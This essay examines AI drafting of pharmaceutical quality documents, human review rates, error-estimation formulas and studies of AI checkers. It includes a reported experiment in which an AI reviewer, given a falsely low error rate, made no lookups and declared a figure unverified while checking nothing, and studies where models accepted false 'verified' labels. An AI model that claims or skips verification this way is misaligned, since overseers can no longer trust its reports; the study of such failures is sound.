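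Supporters of permission based on risk reply that people also write wrong limits and forget steps. The draft annex requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, but Drapeau points out that most companies have never measured the error rate of their human process. IFPMA complains that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people. Under GMP, companies have always dealt with unpredictable people by training them, defining their duties and monitoring their work, and Drapeau thinks they can treat a person and a model working together the same way. A company would qualify a reviewer to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, and would reassess her if the version or task changed.

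A ban may also lead employees to use AI secretly. Sullivan & Cromwell had a strict policy on AI, but whoever prepared the motion ignored it. If a factory forbids all AI drafting, an investigator with a deadline may paste her notes into a chatbot at home, and the company will then have no record of which sentences a model wrote.

Some people would go further and accept a nominal review if AI makes fewer errors than people do. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, objects that what matters is the number of serious failures, which rises if the volume of documents grows faster than the error rate falls. Naito limits this argument to places that anyone can send documents to. It applies less to a factory than to a patent office or a court, because easier drafting doesn't make mixing tanks overheat more often. Even in a factory, though, a nominal review removes the evidence that would show whether AI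 makes fewer errors.

Banning AI from critical uses and permitting it according to risk differ less than they seem to, because deciding which uses are critical is itself a judgement about risk. Permission by risk seems right for documents that a reviewer can check against source records. It is much less convincing for a master production record or a specification, which everyone downstream treats as the standard of correctness. Until a company has measured how many errors its reviewers catch, having people write those documents is the safer default, even where the law allows AI to help.

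### Does a human approver make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human approval can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. The policies then legitimise tools that an agency could not otherwise defend, because the agency can answer any doubt about accuracy by pointing to the human in charge. A factory manager might likewise accept a drafting tool known to produce made-up times because "quality reviews everything anyway".

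Green's examples are mainly government decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where there may be no agreed right answer to check against. A reviewer in a factory can often compare a draft with a temperature log. The requirement for human approval is also much older than AI, and dropping it would leave the tool with no check at all. These replies weaken Green's argument but do not refute it, because they assume that reviewers find the errors. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before relying on it. This is compatible with deciding by risk which documents AI may draft, provided that the company collects the evidence first.

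In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and the technology's reputation is preserved. Elish cites Air France 447, where public accounts dwelt on the pilots' mistakes more than on the automation that had left them so poorly prepared. A reviewer who signs a deviation report with a false time in it is in a similar position if someone else chose the tool and set her deadline.

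In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested food warehouse, under the same Act that governs medicines. He was liable because he had the authority to prevent the violation. The FDA likewise sent its letter about Purolea to the owner. The people who design the system can therefore be held responsible, although within a company the blame may still fall on whoever signed last.

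Drapeau makes a different point, that a company can have a person and a model share the work but not the signature. People have little reason to refuse a document that nobody has to answer for. The remedy for Elish's problem is probably to add a senior manager's signature on the decision to allow AI drafting for each kind of document, with the reasons and the evidence that reviewers can catch the likely errors. The reviewer would then answer for her review, and the manager for whether the chosen tool and process made a proper review possible.

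### Five documents from one tablet plant

A hypothetical plant makes blood-pressure tablets for the United States and Europe. It has just bought a drafting tool and has no data yet on how well its reviewers catch errors.

| Document | Reason | What AI may do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master production record for the tablet | A wrong quantity or missing step would recur in every batch | Nothing | A process engineer prepares it, a second person checks it independently, and the quality unit approves it |
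| Batch production record for Tuesday's mixing | It is the first record of what the operators did, so no earlier source exists | Nothing | The operator and a second person sign each significant step as it happens, and the quality unit reviews the record before release |
| Deviation report on the warm mixing tank | A wrong cause could let a damaged batch reach patients, but most statements have a source record | Word the account from logs and signed statements | The investigator answers for the cause and the list of affected batches, a process engineer confirms them, and the quality unit approves the report |
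| Application to the FDA to extend the shelf life from 24 to 36 months | A wrong result could leave weakened tablets on sale, but the laboratory holds the data | Word the text around tables exported from the laboratory's database | The stability scientist approves the results and conclusions, the quality unit the manufacturing facts, and the head of regulatory affairs the whole application |
| Summary of machine stoppages for the weekly maintenance meeting | The people at the meeting know what happened and would correct it | Draft freely | The maintenance supervisor |

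The plant is stricter with the master production record than the American rules require. It could let AI draft the record and have the quality unit approve it, as the FDA's letter to Purolea allows. But this would save little time, and the plant would probably have to stop using the tool for this work if Europe adopts the ban.

The deviation report is the hardest one to decide on. The investigator decides what caused the excursion and which batches it affected, and the model only puts her findings and the logs into prose. If the final Annex 22 keeps the ban and inspectors regard investigation reports as critical, the plant will have to stop using AI for this report too, so at least a few investigators should stay in practice at writing it themselves.

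In the shelf-life application, the figures go directly from the database to the tables without passing through the model. The surrounding text can still misdescribe them, for example by calling a result "stable" when the tablets lost 4% of their strength. The stability scientist therefore approves the conclusions as well as the numbers, even though the head of regulatory affairs signs the application.

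The stoppage summary needs only a quick read by the supervisor if it is used only in the meeting. If someone later attaches it to a deviation report as proof that the tablet press ran normally, it becomes evidence about a batch, and the investigator should use the press's own log instead.

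## Estimating how many errors will pass review

A company can estimate how many errors will remain in an approved document from three numbers:

errors left = checkable statements × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

A checkable statement, such as a time, a quantity or an account of what an operator did, is one that a reviewer could compare with a source record. The error rate is the share of those statements that the drafting tool gets wrong, and the last factor is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses.

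### A report with 60 statements

Suppose the deviation report on the warm mixing tank contains 60 checkable statements and the tool gets 2% of them wrong. The draft then has 1.2 errors on average. A reviewer who detects 35% of errors leaves an average of 0.78 in the approved report, and one who detects 80% leaves 0.24. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from any factory.

With an average of 0.78 missed errors per report, fewer than 78% of reports contain any, because some contain two or three. At 35% detection, each statement has a 1.3% chance of being wrong and passing review. If errors are independent, the chance that a report contains at least one missed error is 1 − (1 − 0.013)^60, or about 54%. At 80% detection, it is about 21%.

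Errors in real drafts are probably not independent. If the tool picks up the wrong batch number, it may repeat the number in three places, and a reviewer who misses it once will probably miss it every time. If all errors came in threes like this and reviewers caught 35% of them, about 23% of approved reports would contain errors, rather than 54%, but the average would still be 0.78 errors per report. A site that approves 300 reports a year would have about 234 errors in its files either way.

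The formula doesn't cover missing content, because the 60 statements it counts are all in the draft. A company can estimate omissions separately by listing what the report ought to contain. Suppose there are ten required items, the tool leaves out each one 5% of the time, and the reviewer notices 30% of the gaps. That leaves 10 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.35 omissions per report, which is more than the 0.24 wrong statements the better reviewer misses. Checking the figures more carefully would not reduce these omissions.

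### When a better model does not help

Suppose the supplier releases a new model that halves the error rate to 1%. The reviewers see that the drafts have improved and check them less, so they catch 60% of the errors instead of 80%. The approved report then contains an average of 60 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.24 errors, the same as before, because the share of errors that reviewers miss has doubled from 20% to 40%.

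A better model always helps a company whose review is poor, but a company with a fairly good review could lose the whole benefit if its reviewers become less careful. A reviewer who detects 35% of errors already misses 65%, so her miss rate can't double. Even if she stopped reading altogether, the improved drafts would leave 0.6 errors per report, fewer than the 0.78 she left before.

It is uncertain whether detection would fall that far in practice. The cockpit experiments showed that people can miss most failures of a steady machine, but a longer run of correct advice didn't make Manzey's students more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. After changing models, a company shouldn't assume its old detection rate still holds.

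### Measured error rates

Error rates depend on the task. *What’s Going On With Me* describes a test in which GPT-4 rewrote hospital discharge letters for patients. Of 860 sentences, 31 (3.6%) were medically incorrect. The rate ranged from 2.5% in letters about high blood pressure to 4.5% in letters about diabetic kidney disease. GPT-4 also added its own medical information in 24% of the sentences, and a reviewer can't check that information against the original letter.

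GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones can do far better on simpler work. For an experiment on checking in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. An automatic audit found no errors in them. With 140 clean briefs, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2.1% of such briefs contain an error. The result is also weak evidence about error rates in reports that have to explain why a tank overheated.

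### How many errors reviewers catch

The closest measurement to a factory review of AI drafts comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary-care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies that they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of these faulty drafts. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

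PcMED Project doesn't identify the language model, though planted errors test the reviewer more than the model. A bigger limitation is that every physician worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves, or how much of their poor review was due to complacency.

Human reviewers have done much better in other settings. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical records, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost nine-tenths. Speech-recognition errors are easier to catch than a language model's, which usually make sense. A misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, and a doctor may remember what she dictated. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

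Other experiments measured how wrong AI advice affects doctors, although the advice came from a simulated system and not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

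*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made people less accurate than they were with no recommendations. The same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A factory might therefore find that the same reviewer, reading the same report, has a high detection rate for wrong batch numbers and a low one for wrong root causes.

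Lijo restates an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that did use a language model, GPT-4. They chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants working without GPT-4 got the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who used it and 60.0% for those who used it and also received an overview of how to write prompts. The consultants were using GPT-4 to solve a problem, which is closer to an investigator asking for a root cause than to a quality reviewer reading the finished report.

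Recent work on longer documents is less direct. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems, rather than people, look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not measure false alarms, so it's unclear how much time a person would spend dismissing them.

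In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mainly students and researchers in software engineering, about a tool that uses third-party language models to help write literature reviews. The tool requires its users to approve each stage. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 reported high trust in its summaries and reports without further human checking. This suggests that some users would treat a compulsory approval step as a formality. The study didn't test whether anyone found an error, so it can't be used to estimate a detection rate.

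None of these studies took place in a factory. A quality reviewer has a formal duty to check and usually has the source records, which should help her. But a deviation report is much longer than a reply to a patient, and one wrong figure among 60 may be easier to miss. The physicians' result is also a rate per faulty draft, whereas the formula uses a rate per error. Their one-third is therefore not a default value for manufacturing, but it does rule out assuming that trained reviewers catch nearly everything. Until a company has measured its own rate, it could run the formula once with 35% and once with 80% to see whether its decision about AI drafting changes.

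### A 97% saving in drafting time

The most relevant study of a compliance filing measured the drafting, not the review. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoIND, a tool that drafts parts of the application a company needs before it can first test a drug in people. AutoIND, running on GPT-4 Turbo, summarized the laboratory and animal studies for two of Takeda's past applications, which the company's staff had originally written by hand.

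| | First application | Second application |
|---|---|---|
| Source documents | 61 (18,870 pages) | 58 (11,425 pages) |
| Drafting time with AutoIND | 3.7 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Estimated drafting time by hand | About 100 hours | About 100 hours |
| Overall quality score | 69.58% | 77.85% |

The reported 97% saving compares AutoIND's measured time with 100 hours for the original writers, an estimate that experienced staff made from memory. AutoIND's time covers only a first draft. Eser and colleagues did not measure how long an expert would need to make the drafts fit to submit, and they acknowledge that comparing finished documents would have been a more comprehensive test.

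One regulatory writer scored the drafts. Correctness was above 89% in every section, but completeness in the toxicology summaries was only 32% for one application and 59% for the other. The drafts were three to five times as long as expert-written ones and tended to describe methods at length while giving results too little emphasis. In one case, AutoIND's draft and its source gave different onset times for an effect, 7 hours and 11 hours, but the paper doesn't make clear which figure was the draft's. AutoIND also confused "increased" with "decreased".

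Eser and colleagues report finding no critical regulatory errors, which is hard to reconcile with the two examples of a critical error in their own definition. The first is leaving out the mandatory analysis of the dose formulation in animal studies, and the summaries left it out every time. The second is wrongly attributing a NOAEL, the highest dose at which a study finds no harmful effect. AutoIND assigned NOAELs to experiments done outside living animals, where the concept doesn't apply.

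The authors also had a financial interest in the result. Takeda and Weave, which sells AutoIND, jointly paid for the study. The Weave authors are employees and shareholders, and most of the others hold shares in Takeda. The authors do describe the drafts' weaknesses in detail, which makes the paper more useful than its headline result alone.

A person who spends 100 hours writing a summary spends much of that time reading the source documents, so she has already done part of the checking. A reviewer who receives the draft after 3.7 hours has read none of the 18,870 pages. If she has to read the important ones to find a missing analysis, the comparison should include those hours.

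AI drafts can save doctors little time when they reply to patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians in a New York University study saved about 20 seconds per reply, and that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset longer-term gains. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, found that objective time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt their workload was lighter. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply.

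### How long a sensible reviewer checks

Lijo's paper offers a mathematical account of how checking time, detection and time saved fit together. He treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error and the reviewer looks for V minutes, her chance of finding it is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each further minute is worth less than the one before. If κ is 20 minutes, she reaches 35% detection in about 9 minutes and 80% in about 32, but needs an hour to reach 95%.

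She should keep checking until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. Let c be the minutes that a missed error eventually costs someone and R the minutes needed to repair an error found in time. Checking is worthwhile only if the share of drafts that contain an error is above

κ ÷ (c − R)

In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so the threshold is about 0.85%. His formulas then give these results for a reviewer who knows the tool's true error rate:

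| Drafts that contain an error | Minutes of checking | Detection rate | Approved drafts that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |

As the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the approved documents get no better, because the reviewer uses the whole improvement to save time. She is right to do so if a missed error loses 600 minutes. To get cleaner documents from a tool that still needs checking, a company can make errors quicker to find, since halving κ halves the errors left. It can also recheck the 600-minute estimate. If the time lost is actually ten times as long, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, and the reviewer should check for much longer.

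The same formulas can estimate the loss from complacency. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error but the reviewer believes that only 1% do. She checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of the approved drafts contain an error instead of 0.85%. She spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft, but after counting the harm from the extra errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. If she instead thought the tool was ten times worse than it is, the net loss would be only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who isn't sure how good the tool is should therefore lean towards distrust.

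This simplified picture assumes that a draft contains at most one important error, that the reviewer raises no false alarms, and that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. Some students in Manzey's experiments looked without seeing, which casts doubt on the last assumption for people. The constant 0.85% also depends on the particular search curve. But Lijo shows that, whatever the curve, overrating the tool never leads a reviewer to check more than she should or to let fewer errors through.

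### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested parts of this account in 540 short sessions with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or two transposed digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and a computer counted the lookups.

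When Lijo fixed the number of lookups, detection rose quickly at first and then more slowly per lookup:

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Nine lookups were enough to check every line. There were only 25 faulty briefs at each level, so the middle figures are rough.

In another part of the test, the reviewer chose how much to check. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, and Lijo told it the drafter's true error rate. The search formula predicts that checking will increase gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. It switched from none to all nine between error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check starts to save more time than it takes.

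Lijo then told the AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts were faulty when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When the reviewer was given the true rate, no wrong figures survived. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

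Whenever the AI reviewer opened a line that exposed the error, it corrected the brief. Some of Manzey's students looked at the information that exposed an error and still missed it, so the 100% for nine lookups does not predict how well a person who opens nine records will do. The test covers one AI system that received explicit costs in its instructions, and Lijo cautions that it is not direct evidence about people. He works on a company's AI software and used Claude to help prepare the paper. For a factory, the practical lesson of the 3% is that a supplier's accuracy claim could do the same damage if it is wrong and reviewers are told it as fact.

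### Does the time saved survive adequate checking?

Review time limits how much time any drafting tool can save. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an attempt at it. If someone reviews every output, the work can go at most about 3.7 times as fast, even if the model writes instantly and makes no mistakes.

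A company should first decide how many errors it can tolerate, then work out how much checking that requires. If it will accept an average of 0.12 wrong statements in the 60-statement report, and drafts contain an average of 1.2, reviewers have to detect 90% of them. The company should then time reviewers who check thoroughly enough to reach that rate, and compare the time for the whole process, including prompting and corrections, with the time it takes to write and review the report by hand. The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

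| | Written by hand | AI draft, quick read | AI draft, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing or prompting | 240 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Review | 40 min | 30 min | 110 min |
| Corrections | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min |
| Total | 290 min | 50 min | 140 min |
| Errors left | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

Here the AI draft with a full check takes less time and leaves fewer errors than the handwritten report. The quick read is faster still but leaves more errors. To weigh time saved against extra errors, Lijo divides the minutes saved by the number of extra errors, which gives the correction time per error that would cancel the saving. For the consultants with GPT-4 it was about 48 minutes, so the tool was worth using on that task only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less time.

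The manager should compare the quick read with the full check, because the full check is available too. The quick read saves only 90 minutes over the full check and results in 0.66 extra errors, which is about 136 minutes saved per extra error. Reopening a deviation and tracing the affected batches could easily take longer than that. Compared with the handwritten report, the quick read saves 240 minutes for 0.48 extra errors, or 500 minutes per extra error, which a manager might think acceptable.

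The times should be measured with a clock rather than estimated. Lijo notes that in a 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 and misjudged the tools' effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. In the survey by Islam and colleagues, nearly half the participants estimated that the tool saved 25% to 50% of their time, but none of them had completed a full literature review with it, and the questionnaire had no option for saying that it saved no time.

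Some errors should not go into this calculation. If a wrong statement could lead the quality unit to release a damaged batch, the company should set the amount of checking according to the potential harm to patients, and only then consider whether AI drafting still saves time. For some documents it won't, and the investigator may as well write the report herself.

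## Preparing drafts so that errors can be found

The time a full check takes depends partly on the draft. A reviewer may need five minutes to find one temperature in a day's log, but only ten seconds if the draft links to the right line. By Lijo's formulas, faster checks also leave fewer errors in approved reports, even if reviewers concentrate no harder.

### Let fixed software copy the figures

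A language model can get a temperature wrong even with the log in its prompt. Ordinary software that looks up a value and copies it doesn't guess. A company can therefore divide the work between them:

1. The software searches the log for the tank and time in question, takes the highest reading, and stores it under a label such as MAX_TEMP, along with its unit, time and record number.
2. The model writes sentences around the labels without supplying any figures itself.
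3. The software replaces each label with the stored value and rejects the draft if it contains a digit that didn't come from a label.

Numbers in words and phrases such as "almost doubled" would get past the last step, so the software needs rules for those too.

The case for this arrangement is based mainly on how the two kinds of software work. Fixed software gives the same output for the same input, so a company can test it on old records and expect it to process new records in the same format the same way. But if someone sets up the search to read the wrong sensor, every report will contain a wrong temperature that matches its stated source, so an engineer who knows the equipment should approve each search. The reviewer still has to read the sentence around the number, because "fell to 29°C" is wrong if the tank rose to 29°C.

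The nearest experimental evidence is about checking numbers rather than copying them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent scientific papers and had AI systems look for them. In the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 79% of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91% when it had the same instructions and could run code. In the machine-learning papers, which had fewer numerical statements to check, the rate rose from 84% to 87%, a difference that could easily be chance.

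### Link each claim to the passage behind it

A useful link leads to one line of a log or one sentence of a laboratory report and shows it beside the claim. It is safer to fetch the passage first and have the model write from it, because a model that writes first and then looks for a source may cite a passage that is on the same topic but does not support the claim. Fixed software can then confirm that the quoted passage appears word for word at the stated place, but a person has to read the passage and the claim to judge whether one supports the other.

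Zubeldia and colleagues tested whether AI systems catch more citation errors when they have to open the source. Their own system, SKEPTHICAL, must fetch and read the cited paper for each claim it checks. In the astrophysics papers it caught 47% of the planted citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. One of the others, Claude Code, had access to the same papers but never fetched any. In the machine-learning papers SKEPTHICAL caught 53%, while the three best systems caught 58% to 60%, probably because much of that literature was in the models' training data. A factory's maintenance records are unlikely to be in any model's training data, so the astrophysics result is probably the better guide for a manufacturer.

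Even with compulsory reading, SKEPTHICAL missed about half the citation errors, mainly because it never selected the affected claims for checking. It examines only the statements it identifies as key to a paper. Its numerical checks had the same weakness. A drafting tool should therefore not choose which claims to link. Fixed software can instead give every sentence in the report its own row, including sentences with no source, so that the reviewer sees an empty cell where a link is missing.

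### Keep observations apart from conclusions

When a draft combines an observation and a conclusion in one sentence, the link to the source for the observation seems to support the conclusion too. For example, a draft might say "The worn valve seat caused the temperature rise" and link to a technician's inspection of the valve. The technician observed the wear, but the cause is a conclusion. A template can prevent this confusion by listing observations first, each with its source, and then giving each conclusion with the observations for and against it.

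The company also has to decide whether the tool should propose a conclusion. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather using one of three versions of a computer aid, with ten pilots per version. In the simplest version, the pilot sketched a route and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. In the second, the pilot could also ask the computer for a route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain. The third did all of this and also suggested a route automatically at the start.

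In one case the computer made a poor automatic suggestion because it treated the weather forecast as certain, and it suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose that route, compared with three who could ask for a suggestion and four who received one automatically. The groups are so small that chance could easily explain the difference between one and four.

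Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out substantially different routes in detail, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch routes, so they weren't simply obeying the computer. Several of them considered a better route to the west but rejected it solely because part of it had moderate turbulence. They then went back to the computer's route without asking how reliable the forecast around it was. In the same way, an investigator could rule out a faulty sensor because of one reading that doesn't fit, then return to the proposed root cause, a worn valve, without ever testing the valve.

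Leaving everything to the pilots had drawbacks too. One pilot who could only sketch routes chose one that used 24% more fuel than the sensible one. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer could offer several routes for comparison, though they warn that people may then consider only those. For a deviation report, a reasonable compromise is to have the investigator enter the cause she proposes first. The tool would then list the records that fit it, the records that don't, and other causes that would explain the same readings. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation.

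A tool can also describe a problem without saying what to do about it. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong information did less harm when the display only described the icing than when it told pilots how to respond. Wrong information also did more harm when the icing conditions were unfamiliar to the pilots. But Manzey's group found no such benefit from leaving out the recommended actions, possibly because a diagnosis already implies the repair. If so, removing the "recommended action" box from a draft will not protect a reviewer from a wrong root cause.

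Liu and Gao cite one study in which explanations increased overreliance on AI, and another in which they reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. A draft that names the valve as the cause might give the explanation "Wear restricts the flow of cooling water, which raises the temperature." This sounds convincing for any worn valve and gives the reviewer nothing to look up. If the explanation were instead "Cooling-water flow fell from 40 to 12 litres a minute at 14:08, two minutes before the temperature passed its limit," she could check it in half a minute and might find that it was false.

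### State what the tool could not find

When the tool finds no record of an event, the draft should include a note that lists where it searched: "No record found of when the operator noticed the alarm. Searched: batch record, pages 4 to 6, and shift log for 12 May." Software with fixed rules can insert this note whenever a search finds nothing, so that the gap isn't left for the model to fill. "No record found" doesn't mean that the event didn't happen, and only the investigator should decide whether it did.

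Some tools attach a confidence value to each statement. Such values helped pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that detected icing. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw these changes stalled significantly less often because of ice. They were also more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better.

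This is encouraging, but the confidence value helps only if it rises and falls with the aid's accuracy. When a language model writes "confidence: 90%", the 90% is generated text like the rest of the draft. A company could test it by checking how many of a few hundred statements marked 90% are right. Until then, a note of what the tool searched for and didn't find is more useful, because the reviewer can repeat the search.

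### Check completeness against an outside list

To notice a test that nobody ran, a reviewer needs a list of what the report should contain, and the list has to come from somewhere other than the draft. Someone who knows the rules can go through the regulation and turn each duty into a question, then add the requirements of the site's own procedures and the product's master record. For the warm mixing tank, the list might include:

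- Which other batches could the problem have affected, and how did the investigator look for them?
- Which tests does the procedure require after a temperature excursion, and where is each result?
- What follow-up does the report commit the site to, and who is responsible for it?

If a model reads the draft before listing what the report should cover, its list will probably follow the draft's headings. A list based on old reports will omit whatever they omitted. Purolea's owner could have learned about process validation from a list based on the regulation, but not from the documents her AI agents wrote.

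Litvak provides the best evidence that AI checkers need such a list too, since all seven of the planted errors that no system caught were deletions. In one paper, he removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. He also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when given both the original and the edited document.

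A list doesn't guarantee better judgement. In a preliminary test, Liu and Gao asked a DeepSeek model to judge 30 pairs of computer functions, each with a security flaw in one version and the flaw repaired in the other. Without help, the model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When it worked through a list of safety conditions, it did so in only 5 or 6, because it declared more functions safe. An analysis program had built the list from the code under review, which is comparable to building a completeness list from the draft. The test was small and involved no people, but a reviewer who has completed a checklist might also assume that the report is sound. Each item should therefore require a record number or a reason why it doesn't apply, and the reviewer should judge the conclusion separately.

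### A second AI as checker

A second AI could check the draft before the reviewer sees it. In Litvak's test, eleven systems together caught 93 of 100 planted errors, while the best single system caught 71. That system cost about 30 cents per paper, so the price is unlikely to stop a manufacturer from using several.

The reviewer's time is a bigger constraint. The best system made 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and each paper had ten planted errors. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error may have identified real faults in the original papers, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms. Litvak also used an AI to match comments to the planted errors and checked only a sample of the results.

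Other tests did measure false alarms. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. They examined 316 of its flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker also found 60% of 90 planted errors, but only 56% of those in running text, which makes up most of a deviation report. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unaltered papers, and for most systems fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. For flags about mathematics, the rate was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A reviewer who finds that two out of three flags of one kind are wrong may start dismissing them all.

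A checker also needs the source records. Bianchi's checker detected that one paper overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. It had no search tool, so the true size must have come from its training. Its training would not have helped it catch a wrong batch number.

A checker also should not rely on the drafting tool's own assurances, such as a label reading "verified against temperature log". In their main study, Liu and Gao tested how models respond to similar notes on code, using 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it. Lijo's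 AI reviewer similarly made few lookups after he told it that few drafts were faulty.

Telling models to treat the assurances as unproven seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Results were better when a model first compared each note with the code and the final judgement took into account which notes had proved false. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model and by about half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been chance. A manufacturer can remove "verified" labels before the checker sees the draft, or have the checker test each label separately against the record.

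### Shared blind spots and a reassuring result

Two checkers are worth much less than they seem to be if they miss the same errors. Suppose each misses a share *q* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their results, which is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If each misses 40%, together they miss 16% when *r* is 0, about 28% when it is 0.5, and 40% when it is 1.

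Models of similar origin are likely to have a higher *r*. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers refine them in similar ways, so a phrase that is probable enough for one model to write may also be probable under the model that checks it. The extreme case is a model checking its own writing. When Litvak ran the same models on the same papers again, the second run found nothing new.

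Differences in method between reviewers may matter as much as differences in origin. On astrophysics papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for pairs of reviewers. For SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code, the correlation on citation and numerical errors was only about 0.04; one read the cited papers, while the other often wrote code to check the numbers. For a factory, this suggests that fixed software that compares every figure with the log would complement a language model better than a second language model reading the same draft. Neither the software nor a language model will detect a missing test unless instructed to check for one.

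A clean result from a checker can also make the reviewer less careful, as when Alberdi's X-ray readers found fewer of the cancers that their aid had left unmarked. This could do the most harm when the draft omits something. In the earlier example, the tool omits an average of 0.5 items from a report that requires ten, and the reviewer notices 30% of the omissions, leaving 0.35. If a checker finds none of the omissions and its clean result makes her notice only 10%, she leaves 0.45. The report could then have more missing tests even if the checker reduces the number of wrong figures.

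The checker's output should therefore show the reviewer where to start, instead of giving a green tick. It could read: "Compared 54 of 60 statements with their records and found no conflicts. Six statements have no source. Did not check for missing content."

### One paragraph taken apart

Suppose an AI-drafted report on the mixing tank contains this paragraph:

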